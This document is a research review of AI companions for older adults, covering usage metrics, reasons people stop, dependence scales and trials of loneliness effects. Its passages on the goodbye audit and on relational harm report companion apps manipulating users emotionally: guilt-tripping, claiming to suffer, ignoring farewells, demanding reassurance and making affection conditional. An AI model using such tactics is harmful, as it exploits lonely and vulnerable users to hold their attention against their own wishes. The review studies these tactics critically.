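| Satisfaction | 95% call it helpful, on the likeliest reading | 74% report better or much better quality of life | Interviews about perceived benefits | — | Usability, acceptability and intention to use |
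| Frequency | 30 to 37 interactions a day | Active on 17.9% to 100% of days | — | Three patterns of engagement | 473 sessions |
| Retention | — | — | — | — | — |
| Loneliness | Users' opinion of whether the robot helped | 80% feel less lonely when it is with them | Change compared with a control group | No significant change | — |
| Dependence | — | — | — | — | — |
| Reasons for stopping | — | — | — | — | — |
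| Length of follow-up | At least 30 days | At least 30 days, with an average of nine months since registration | Two months | — | Three days |

The ARC study's session count comes closest to measuring retention, since 80 people completing six sessions each would have produced 480, but the sessions cover only three days. The 2024 ElliQ survey lasted long enough to measure retention, and the company had the usage data, but the survey included only people who had already passed 30 days and did not report what happened to the others.

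Its question about connecting with other people is also the closest any of the five comes to asking about displacement. None reports whether users became distressed when the companion was unavailable or had trouble limiting their use. ElliQ's makers could have asked about distress when some robots developed faults that needed a technician's visit. A few days without a working robot would have shown whether users were mildly inconvenienced or not coping.

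## Does continued use mean success, and stopping mean failure?

Whether someone keeps using a companion is only weak evidence of whether it is worth having. People keep talking to devices that misunderstand them, and some apps try to persuade users to stay when they say goodbye. Other people stop because they feel better. Even if New York published the retention rate missing from its ElliQ results, officials would still need to know how both those who kept using it and those who stopped were doing.

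### When more use meant more trouble

Zubatiy and colleagues came to distrust usage figures through their own projects, which have involved more than 100 participants over eight years. In their early smart-speaker deployments, they followed previous research in treating heavy use as success. They counted interactions per person and judged each deployment against the previous one.

Three ten-week deployments of a speaker raised doubts about whether the amount of use measures success. The 26 pairs, each made up of a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, produced 9,328 interactions. But some people with high counts were unhappy with the speaker, and others benefited without using it. For example, if a wife set up her husband's reminders, her interactions could help him even though he never gave a command.

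*It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy et al., 2025) describes a 20-week medication-reminder study with seven pairs of participants. The people with cognitive impairment had an average age of 76. At set times, a Google speaker asked whether they had taken their medicine. If someone said yes, it acknowledged the answer and ended the exchange. If they couldn't remember, it suggested checking the pillbox.

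The researchers identified breakdowns in 324 of the 844 logged interactions (38%). They counted a breakdown whenever the smart speaker's reply failed to meet the user's expectations, so the figure includes stilted and unexplained answers as well as misheard words. One man who asked whether he had taken his pills that day said he "just needed a simple yes or no," but the speaker had said it didn't know how to help and told him to try again in a different way.

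The usual measures gave little sign of the problem, and an evaluator who had only those would have called the deployment a clear success. Engagement rose steadily, and participants gave the system an average usability score of 85 out of 100, although they filled in that questionnaire after the first four weeks, so their scores could not reflect later breakdowns.

It wasn't a clear failure either, because most interactions had no breakdown and both the older adults and their care partners valued the check-ins. Seven pairs are too few to establish a typical error rate, and the speaker predated language models, so 38% is a poor estimate for current companions. The study does show that usage can rise while more than a third of interactions break down.

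### When success leaves no trace

Robin, the same group's newer language-model program, creates the opposite problem. Suppose it tells a resident during a morning check-in that rain is due and the choir meets at three. She doesn't answer, but she takes an umbrella and goes to choir. The log records no interaction, just as it would if she hadn't heard the message.

During set-up, one participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it *just work*?" For a reminder, needing to do nothing is close to ideal. A resident who hears about the choir once and goes is better served than one who has to ask for the schedule five times, but the second resident has more interactions.

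This argument is weaker for companionship. A person can benefit from a weather report without replying to it, but it is harder to see how a robot relieves the loneliness of someone who never answers it. There are exceptions, such as the Echo Dot users who simply liked having a voice in the house.

The length of a conversation doesn't show whether it was any good. Some exchanges with Robin last more than five minutes and include dozens of turns, which wasn't possible with the old speakers. But a former English teacher said that Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a website of study guides that students use instead of reading the book.

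Zubatiy and colleagues now talk to participants every week instead of waiting until the end, and they recommend giving people's own accounts more weight than counts. Their participants have described the benefits as relief, companionship, trust and independence, never as a number of interactions. The advice is sensible, but interviews have weaknesses too. New York's 95% figure was also based on what users said. People may give polite answers to a researcher who visits every week, and those who have stopped using the technology may no longer be available to interview, though logs at least record the day they stopped.

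### Eighteen months with RoBoHoN

Use and well-being can also change in different directions when the device works reasonably well. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes five women in Japan, aged 85 to 90, who lived alone. Three had mild cognitive impairment, and two had psychosis that began late in life. Each had a RoBoHoN, a small talking robot made by Sharp that greets its user, chats, and gives the date, weather and news. Before the 18 months began, the women had tried the robot for two to five months and then gone two months without it, so some of the novelty had probably worn off.

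All five used the robot in daily life with only occasional help from relatives or the research team. At 18 months, their usability scores ranged from 72.5 to 87.5 out of 100, where 70 or more is generally acceptable. Four wanted to keep the robot. This is an impressive record of sustained use for women of this age with memory problems or delusions, whom many studies exclude.

Their depression and loneliness scores did not improve consistently. The 87-year-old in the first case talked to the robot every day and wanted to keep it, yet her score on a 15-point depression scale rose from 6 to 11 (higher is worse). Her loneliness score fell from 51 to 39 in the first eight months but returned to 48 by the end.

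By contrast, the 86-year-old in the fifth case improved on both scales. Her loneliness score fell from 34 to 26 and her depression score from 1 to 0. Yet she was the only one who declined to keep the robot, because its conversation was repetitive.

Neither woman's scores show how the robot affected her. The first woman's doctors attributed her rise in depression to severe kidney failure. She might have been worse off without the robot, which her daughter said often eased tense moments. The other woman had started going to day care more often and seeing more of her family, either of which could have made her less lonely.

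Five cases without a comparison group can't show how large an effect a companion has or how common any outcome is, but they can disprove a general rule. One woman kept using a companion while her depression worsened, and another became less lonely and then stopped using hers. A service that treated continued use as improvement and stopping as failure would have been wrong about both.

The results can also be read more favourably, because all five women's loneliness scores were lower at 18 months than at the start, by between 2 and 12 points. But three of the scores fell by four points or less, and the study overlapped with the pandemic, so the women may have been less lonely because visitors returned as restrictions eased. The starting scores may also have been unusually high, because the researchers appear to have taken them at the end of the two months without the robot, when the women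 may have been missing it.

The evidence for sustained use is incomplete because the researchers could no longer collect interaction logs after a commercial model replaced the customised robots in January 2022. For the last ten months, they had to rely on what the women and their families told them. Much of the use consisted of short, predictable exchanges, such as a greeting followed by the weather. In interviews after four months, participants and relatives complained most often about the quality of the conversation. The robot probably scored high on usability more because it was easy to operate and had become a habit than because it was good company.

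Benefits can also fade while people are still using a device. The case series cites a study of the Hyodol doll in which depressive symptoms had fallen significantly after three months, but the improvement was no longer evident after six. A city that only counted the dolls still switched on at six months would have missed this.

Some users may have little room to improve. *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions* (Rebola and Malle, 2021) followed 19 residents of independent and assisted living facilities who had robotic pets for six months. The residents showed little depression or loneliness at the start, and neither decreased. A robotic pet could still be worth having if its owner enjoys it.

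That is the best argument for taking continued use seriously. People generally know what they like, and a questionnaire about loneliness doesn't cover every reason for keeping a companion. The woman with kidney disease valued the robot's steady presence in her day. Her depression score went up, but it would be presumptuous to tell her that the robot had therefore failed. The argument works only if people keep using a companion because they want to.

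### When a companion makes it hard to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user, chat briefly with each app, and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people checked them for emotional manipulation.

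| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The abstract gives this figure for all 1,200 goodbyes, but including Flourish would lower the average to 31%. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed that the companion would suffer. Others hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. Flourish is a well-being app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. Its result shows that a companion can accept a goodbye without using these tactics.

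To test whether the tactics worked, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. After an ordinary farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer, but not by as much.

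Enjoyment did not explain the difference. The "one more thing" reply worked by making people curious, while more forceful replies made them angry enough to argue. In a second experiment, people who received the curiosity reply stayed longer than those who received an ordinary goodbye, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone had sent at least one message after a manipulative reply. In 75%, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. A usage log would record these extra messages as engagement.

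These experiments measured use over minutes rather than months, and someone who stays another minute and a half tonight may be more likely to delete the app next week. In a further experiment, people who read the needy or coercive replies said they would be more likely to stop using such an app, whereas the curiosity reply had no such effect. If people act on those intentions, needy and coercive replies could reduce sustained use, while tactics that users don't resent could prolong it.

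It is also unclear how far the findings apply to older people. The participants were adults of all ages, and the audit did not include ElliQ, Hyodol or any other product designed for older people. Hyodol's script about waiting all day for its owner resembles the replies that claimed the companion would suffer, but the doll uses it when the owner comes home, not when the owner tries to leave, and the experiments did not test a greeting like this.

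Shorter conversations aren't automatically better, either. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Designing with Tensions*, interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. When a chatbot suggested turning to friends instead, some felt rejected, especially if they hadn't finished what they wanted to say. One woman talked to AI around midnight because her friends were asleep. If a chatbot had cut her off, she would have used it less without becoming any closer to other people.

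### Why people stop

*When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps* (Kidman, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of apps for exercise, diet, alcohol, smoking and mental health, with 525,824 participants in total. A median of about 70% of users stopped within 100 days, with the steepest losses at the beginning. In two studies half the users stopped within days, while in another it took about 240 days for half to stop.

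Some of that variation comes from how studies define abandonment. One study counted people as having abandoned an app after seven days without use, another after 14 days, and a third after four weeks. Someone who didn't use the app during a two-week holiday would have abandoned it under the first two definitions but not the third.

Alcohol apps had some of the highest abandonment rates, at 95% to 97%. Kidman and colleagues suggest that people download them in a burst of motivation and give up when it becomes hard to keep going. But a man who has cut down for good has no reason to keep recording his drinks, and his usage data would look the same as those of a man who stopped recording because he had started drinking heavily again.

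Only six of the 18 studies asked people why they had stopped. Kidman and colleagues found 22 reasons, ranging from lost data and annoying notifications to reaching a goal, but did not estimate how common each one was. The users were adults in general. For AI companions, most reasons for stopping fit into five groups: the need has been met, something better has replaced the companion, it has disappointed the user, the user has lost an ability it requires, or the user has died or moved into care.

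*Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026), an interview study of 20 users of AI companions and chatbots, provides the clearest example of a need being met. One user had talked to a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to make sense of social situations, then deleted it after realising they could now do this alone. "It was like a successful therapy," they said. Another was using Claude to cope with a stressful period and planned to stop when it was over. A third had cut back after getting married but still liked to check on the companion occasionally, comparing it to a little zoo inside the computer.

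Nobody measured whether these people were better off, and Eom and Renner recruited them through Reddit forums rather than from an older population. A walker is no longer needed once a hip heals, while loneliness may be less likely to pass for an 88-year-old whose friends have died. But grief can ease, and a widow who talks to a robot every evening during her first winter alone may no longer want it by the second winter.

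When someone replaces one product with another, the first product's retention falls, but the user may not have less support. Kidman and colleagues found that some people download several apps, keep the one that suits them and delete the rest. In *Possibilities, usage and needs of an app-based health prevention among seafarers*, a survey of working-age people, 16% of those who had stopped using a health app had found a better one. Older chatbot users switch too. A 67-year-old man told Shi and colleagues that if one AI doesn't give him the answer he wants, he asks others until one does. His case shows that "better" can mean more agreeable, which may not be good for him.

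When people call abandonment a failure, they usually have disappointment in mind. In the seafarers' survey, the most common reason for stopping was loss of interest, at 42%. The woman who gave up RoBoHoN because it repeated itself was also disappointed, but she acknowledged that it gave reliable information and was better than being alone. A companion can help someone for a year before she tires of it.

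Someone who loses the ability to use a companion may need it more than before. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* reports that one of the 73 participants in a Japanese trial of a robot called BOCCO emo left because of a hearing problem. Hearing loss can also make it hard to follow conversations with friends, so that person may have lost two sources of company at once. Forgetfulness was a major difficulty for the older adults in *Use or Non-Use of Gerontechnology*, some of whom could not remember their cash machine PIN. They were explaining why they didn't use technology in general, but a companion that requires a password would exclude them in the same way.

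A single dropout rate can combine these opposite situations. *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study* reports on 17 psychiatric outpatients who left a study of a support app. Six said their health problems were too severe, and five were using something else to relax, including two who were getting help in person. Participants could give more than one reason, so these groups may overlap, and leaving the study is not the same as abandoning the app. Still, those who were too ill to continue probably needed attention, while those who had found help elsewhere may have been doing well.

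Among very old users, deaths and moves can lower retention even if nobody is dissatisfied. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a three-month comparison of two robots, NAO and PARO, in which several participants with dementia died or left the centre or unit. If 100 people receive a doll and 15 die while still using it, retention can't be higher than 85%. A move is harder to interpret than a death, because the owner may have left the doll behind either because the care home had no Wi-Fi or because they now had people to talk to.

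The five groups leave out people who stop because the product is harming them. In *Understanding the Role of Healthy Eating and Fitness Mobile Apps*, a study of young people, two of the 32 who had stopped using an app did so because of an eating disorder, and one of them called the app "toxic". One ElliQ user skipped bingo to talk to the robot. If an older person noticed that she was doing the same and unplugged it, stopping would be a success.

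They also leave out people whose provider ends the service. Frequency of use may not predict who would suffer most when that happens. Shi and colleagues interviewed a 76-year-old woman who lives alone and uses AI only several times a month, which made her one of the least frequent users in the study. Yet she said that if AI was her only option and it refused to help her, "I think I will be in a breakdown". She was imagining the situation, and people often cope better than they expect. But a provider that used activity to judge which users were most at risk would rank her near the bottom.

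### Better or worse off

The table below groups people by whether they kept using the companion (rows) and whether their scores got better or worse (columns). Retention measures only the first, but a service that wants to help people also needs to know the second. The companion did not necessarily cause the change in scores. The examples from the RoBoHoN series include a 90-year-old who used the robot to orient herself in the morning and wanted to keep it.

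None of these studies documents an older person who was worse off after they stopped using an AI companion. Researchers seldom measure how people are doing after they stop, so the lack of documented cases doesn't show that they are rare. Even the woman who gave up RoBoHoN had her last assessment at the end of the 18 months, so her scores don't show how she managed without it.

| | Better off | Worse off |
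|---|---|---|
| Continues | A 90-year-old's loneliness fell from 45 to 33, and she wanted to keep RoBoHoN | An 87-year-old's depression rose from 6 to 11 as her kidney disease progressed, and she wanted to keep RoBoHoN |
| Stops | An 86-year-old's loneliness fell from 34 to 26, and she chose not to keep RoBoHoN | No documented case. The nearest is the 76-year-old who expected a "breakdown" if AI was her only option and refused to help |

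## When does continued use become harmful dependence?

Relying on a device can make a person more independent. A woman who can't walk far may need a wheelchair to reach the shops, the polling station and her sister's house. She would be badly off without it, but that isn't a reason for her to use it less. Activists in the independent living movement, which disabled people started in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, argued that independence means being in charge of one's own life, with whatever help that takes. By that standard, the man in the retirement community who could no longer see the clock gained some independence when he began asking his Echo for the time.

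AI companions might help in the same way. Someone who lies awake worrying at night could talk to one for ten minutes and go back to sleep. Someone else could use one to rehearse a difficult phone call to her son. Both might be functionally reliant on their companions for years without being harmed.

But a wheelchair can help its user visit a sister, while an AI companion offers conversation, as the sister does. The companion could therefore replace human contact, which its user already has too little of.

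Distress at being without an AI companion is part of the definition of emotional dependence, but it can't show by itself that the person would have been better off never having had one. A wheelchair user would also be distressed, with good reason, if someone took her wheelchair away.

### What would make reliance harmful

The most obvious danger is that an AI companion displaces human contact. Someone who spends an hour with a robot loses little if they would otherwise have watched television, but more if they would have played bingo with the neighbours. Even slight human contact may be worth protecting. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which exchanging daily texts with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than chatting with a supportive AI.

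Loss of control is a separate problem. The ElliQ user who skipped bingo said she preferred the robot, so she may have been doing what she wanted. It would be different if she had meant to go but couldn't stop using the robot. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic use as a pattern that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. It cites researcher Daniel Kardefelt-Winther's earlier warning against calling frequent use of a technology a problem when the user is still in control and functioning well. Under this definition, someone who spends two hours a day with a companion could be unharmed, while someone who spends 20 minutes but keeps trying to stop could have a problem.

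Distress is more worrying when it persists, or when it comes from having nobody else to talk to. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational harm from AI companions, felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". This wasn't withdrawal, because the companion was still available. Without it, the person would still have lacked friends and would have had one fewer place to talk about it.

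Exploitation depends on the companion's behavior as well as the user's. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them and made their love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Another participant's parents had not supported her going to a concert, and her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her. At least some of these users were young, and the companions were not designed for older people. But Hyodol's maker also gave its doll a dependent character. An older woman who stays home because she thinks the doll will be lonely is making a real sacrifice for a need that a scriptwriter invented.

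A person can have one of these problems without the others. Someone might have no trouble controlling her use but see her friends less, or see her friends as often as before but feel frantic whenever the internet fails. A single score for "dependence" can easily obscure which problem a person has.

### How researchers measure dependence

The scales draw heavily on addiction research. Suh and colleagues adapted the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers preoccupation with the chatbot, interference with tasks and sleep, hiding one's use, and turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. They left out the original items about feeling anxious or irritable without access and trying unsuccessfully to cut down, because another measure in their survey covered similar ground. Their score for problematic use therefore omits two of the clearest signs of dependence.

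Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used separate scales for problematic use and emotional dependence. The emotional dependence scale measures distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents the HAABI scale, which also covers guilt about neglecting the AI and a wish to comfort it. Those items could help detect a companion that exploits its user's kindness, which most addiction scales were not designed to do.

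Measures of loneliness and social contact are much better established for older people than measures of dependence are. For example, the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale was designed for older people living in the community, and it measures how many relatives and friends a person sees, can confide in and can call on for help. Among the studies of dependence discussed here, only *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) restricted its sample to older people. The researchers wrote four questions of their own and put them to 168 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company.

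The questions cover whether people rely on AI to calm down, feel unsettled when it is unavailable, find it hard to limit their conversations with it, and struggle to manage their emotions without it. Answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is their average. The answers were consistent with one another (0.852, where 1 is perfect), but Chen and colleagues do not present the questions as a validated scale or set a threshold for harmful dependence.

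Suppose one woman answers 5, 4, 1 and 2. She turns to the AI when upset and misses it when it is down, but has no trouble ending a conversation. Another answers 2, 2, 5 and 3. She seldom uses it to calm down, but she can't stop talking to it. Both score 3. The first woman may have a useful habit, while the second probably needs help. A service would have to look at the separate answers to tell them apart.

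### What the randomised trials found

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest trial. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

In the revised version of the paper, none of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text chatbots, and that these advantages shrank with heavier use. Articles that still cite those benefits rely on an analysis the researchers have since replaced.

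People who chose to talk for longer did tend to be lonelier and more dependent at the end of the trial, and to see less of other people. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to a longer or shorter time. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to almost 28. People having a bad month may well talk for longer, so their troubles could be causing the extra use.

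The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so comparing typing with speaking could not show whether chatbots in general make people lonelier.

The topics people were assigned did seem to affect whom they said they would prefer to talk to. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) study the same 981 people, who said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to impersonal topics.

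Because the topics were assigned at random, a general change in the public mood over those four weeks can't easily explain this pattern. Talking with an AI about personal matters probably made people more willing to do it again. That could be an early step towards displacement, but it could also mean people had learned what the chatbot was good for. The participants reported a preference, and the trial found no significant effect of assignment on how much they actually socialised.

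In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared chatbot users with people who used no chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 adults to text with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health, loneliness or relationships overall. The researchers measured loneliness and social health with established questionnaires of about 20 items each, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

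Their other main finding is that, within the chatbot group, people who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. That impact could be good or bad, because participants rated the effect from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers counted only the distance from 4. Someone who said Replika had greatly helped her friendships would get the same score as someone who said it had ruined them. This is also a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned people to see the chatbot as humanlike.

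Four weeks after the trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the researchers checked who was still using Replika or the word games, and found the word games more habit-forming. This is evidence against the idea that companion apps hook anyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion because they are lonely, since these participants took up Replika because a study paid them to.

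Attachment to AI can grow without dependence. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues followed 149 people for five weeks in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. They encouraged 89 people to use an AI tool for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. Suh and colleagues, who later followed up the same people, wrote that neither group reported a measurable increase in dependency.

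Together, the trials suggest that a few minutes of use a day for a month is unlikely to do much harm to the average adult. They can't rule out harm to a small minority, or harm that takes a year to develop.

### A year of chosen use

Controlling how people use a companion is difficult in longer studies, so researchers observe how people choose to use it. Suh and colleagues contacted 114 of Chandra's participants a year later. Those who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, had higher scores for problematic use. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. The main warning sign was using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties, even among people whose original motive was practical.

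If this is right, counting conversations will miss most of the risk. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured problematic use only once, at the end, and so can't show that it increased. They also recorded emotional use in the same survey, and one part of the problematic-use scale covers turning to AI for relief from anxiety or helplessness. People who use AI for emotional support will tend to score higher on that part almost by definition.

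In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The others often used them more socially than before, including some who had not started using them for company.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who were using them intensively a year later tended to have lower well-being. The same was true of using chatbots for companionship and confiding in them. Zhang and colleagues multiply the strengths of these two links to estimate an "indirect" link between early use and later well-being. By this route, a person one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) above average in early use would have well-being 0.02 to 0.03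 standard deviations lower a year later. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being.

Time with other people appeared to explain much of the pattern. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with people in person (−0.17 for intensity of use), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect association of roughly −0.02 between intensity of use and well-being. This is consistent with chatbot use displacing time with people, but the researchers asked about that time only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being. They therefore can't tell whether people saw others less because they used the chatbot or were already seeing others less before they used it heavily.

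The study may also understate harm among the heaviest chatbot users, because they were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but nobody knows how the heavy users who didn't return were doing.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. At any one time, between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

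The results depend on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

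Both measures support the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but only the narrower one supports the idea that chatbots make loneliness worse. The broader measure is more stable, which casts some doubt on the second idea, but a stable measure may be slow to reflect changes in how someone feels. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Aalto University in Finland, compared what Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. It matched them with similar Reddit users, including people who used ChatGPT, people who used voice assistants and people who posted about neither. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more in the Replika users' posts than in the other groups'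 posts. The Replika users also wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief.

Reddit posts avoid relying on people to remember how they felt a year ago. But a person who joins a forum where others discuss their loneliness may start writing about her own without being any lonelier. The date of a first post is also not the date of first use. Matching can only account for what people reveal online, so it would miss a divorce that someone never mentioned. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the work one of the first causal studies of its kind, but reports that the researchers don't think it definitively answers whether emotional support from AI is good or bad for people.

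### Lonely people may simply use companions more

All these correlations could arise even if companions did no harm. Suppose that in a group of 200 people, 100 are lonely. Sixty of the lonely people and 20 of the others use a companion heavily, and it has no effect on how any of them feel. Of the 80 heavy users, 60 (75%) are lonely, compared with 40 (33%) of the other 120. Someone who surveyed this group might wrongly conclude from the correlation that companions make people lonely.

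Following people over time helps, but it doesn't settle whether using a companion made them lonelier. Suppose a man's wife dies in January. He starts talking to a companion in February, while friends are still bringing him meals. By July the friends have returned to their own lives, and he is lonelier than he was in the spring. His use of the companion increased before his loneliness did, but his wife's death could have caused both.

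Both processes may also occur together. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle, in which people with few contacts turn to a companion, see even less of others and become lonelier. This is plausible, and it fits Folk and Dunn's result for emotional isolation. However, the evidence that people with few contacts turn to companions is stronger than the evidence that they then see less of others and become lonelier.

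A trial could separate the two by randomly varying how much people use a companion. For example, it could limit half of a group of heavy users to 15 minutes a day and see whether they went out more or were just lonelier in the evenings. None of the trials above did this.

### Do these findings apply to older people?

Most of the evidence comes from people much younger than ElliQ's users. The average age of the Character.AI users who completed both surveys was 28.7, and the oldest was 66. The 18 people Yuan and colleagues interviewed were all 50 or younger. Folk and Dunn's participants had an average age of 40. The life events Hedrih lists from Folk and Dunn's surveys are moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. Widowhood, a fall or the loss of a driving licence would matter more to many people over 80.

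Age could change the results in either direction. An 85-year-old who sees nobody from Monday to Friday has little human contact to lose, so a companion may mostly displace silence and television. But if she can't go out, the contact she has depends on other people's decisions. If her son visits less because she has the robot, a scale that measures her self-control won't detect that change.

Studies of adults in general offer a few hints about age. An exploratory analysis in the first version of Fang and colleagues' paper linked greater age with slightly higher emotional dependence at the end of the month. But the average participant was about 40, so this may mostly reflect differences between people in their thirties and fifties. Suh and colleagues tested nine personal characteristics, including loneliness and impulsivity, and found that only age was reliably associated with problematic use,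 so results from one age group may not hold for another.

Chen and colleagues' survey in Guangzhou is the most relevant evidence. It covered 427 people aged 60 to 89, of whom 168 had used AI in the previous three months for company, for reassurance or to express feelings. They probably mostly used general chatbots or similar apps, since the questionnaire listed Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi. Among people with an average number of social contacts, users scored about 1.2 points lower than otherwise similar non-users on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few contacts and 0.7 among those with relatively many.

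Among the users, though, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Each extra point on the five-point dependence score was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, even after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI and how many contacts they had. Two people who talk to a chatbot equally often may therefore differ greatly in how dependent and lonely they are.

These results don't contradict the studies of younger people, because Zhang and colleagues compared heavier with lighter users, while Chen and colleagues compared users with people who did not use AI for company at all. But the Guangzhou survey has the same weakness as the others, perhaps to a greater degree, because it questioned people only once. Using AI may have made some people less lonely, or people in good spirits may be more willing to try something new, and the loneliest may rely on it most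 because nothing else calms them. The researchers recruited through health centres and community activities, so they would also have missed many people who never leave home.

| Study | People | Ages | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Average 40 | Four weeks | No significant effect of assignment on loneliness or dependence, but worse outcomes among people who chose to talk longer |
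| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 18–72, average 34 | Three weeks | No significant overall effect of a companion compared with word games |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 followed up | 18–66, average 29 | About a year | Small indirect links between heavier use and lower well-being |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | Average 40 | One year | Greater use predicted more loneliness on one measure but not on the other |
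| Yuan and colleagues | Nearly 2,000 Reddit users and 18 interviewees | Interviewees 18–50 | Two years of posts | More signs of loneliness and depression in users' posts |
| Chen and colleagues | 427 | 60–89, average 71 | One survey | Users less lonely than non-users, but more dependent users lonelier |

Trials with older people have mostly measured outcomes other than dependence. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis, pooled eight studies with 611 participants. The studies' main outcomes were depression and loneliness, and the longest lasted 12 weeks. In any of them, a companion that relieved loneliness for three months and then became hard to do without would have appeared successful.

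MIT Media Lab's *Investigating how usage of chatbots for social and emotional purposes affects loneliness* describes the study best placed to fill this gap, a one-month study of 225 people aged 65 and over, designed partly to find out whether chatbots complement human relationships or compete with them. No results appear to have been published. A month is too short to settle whether AI companions displace people, but the results could show whether older users respond differently from the 40-year-olds in Fang and colleagues' trial.

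### When a companion disappears

Even someone who uses a companion sensibly can suffer when it changes or is taken away. The company may close, a new language model may change how the companion talks, or researchers may take the robot back when a study ends. Researchers could use any of these events to test whether people had become dependent, but they have surprisingly rarely done so.

Older users' reactions to losing a robot are especially poorly documented. The people who asked to keep the *Co-STAR* robot for longer evidently liked it, but that doesn't show how they felt once it was gone. In the RoBoHoN series, the women may have been lonelier during their two months without a robot. One was confused when a replacement robot restarted its count of days. She had lost only a small piece of shared history, but even that may matter to someone with dementia.

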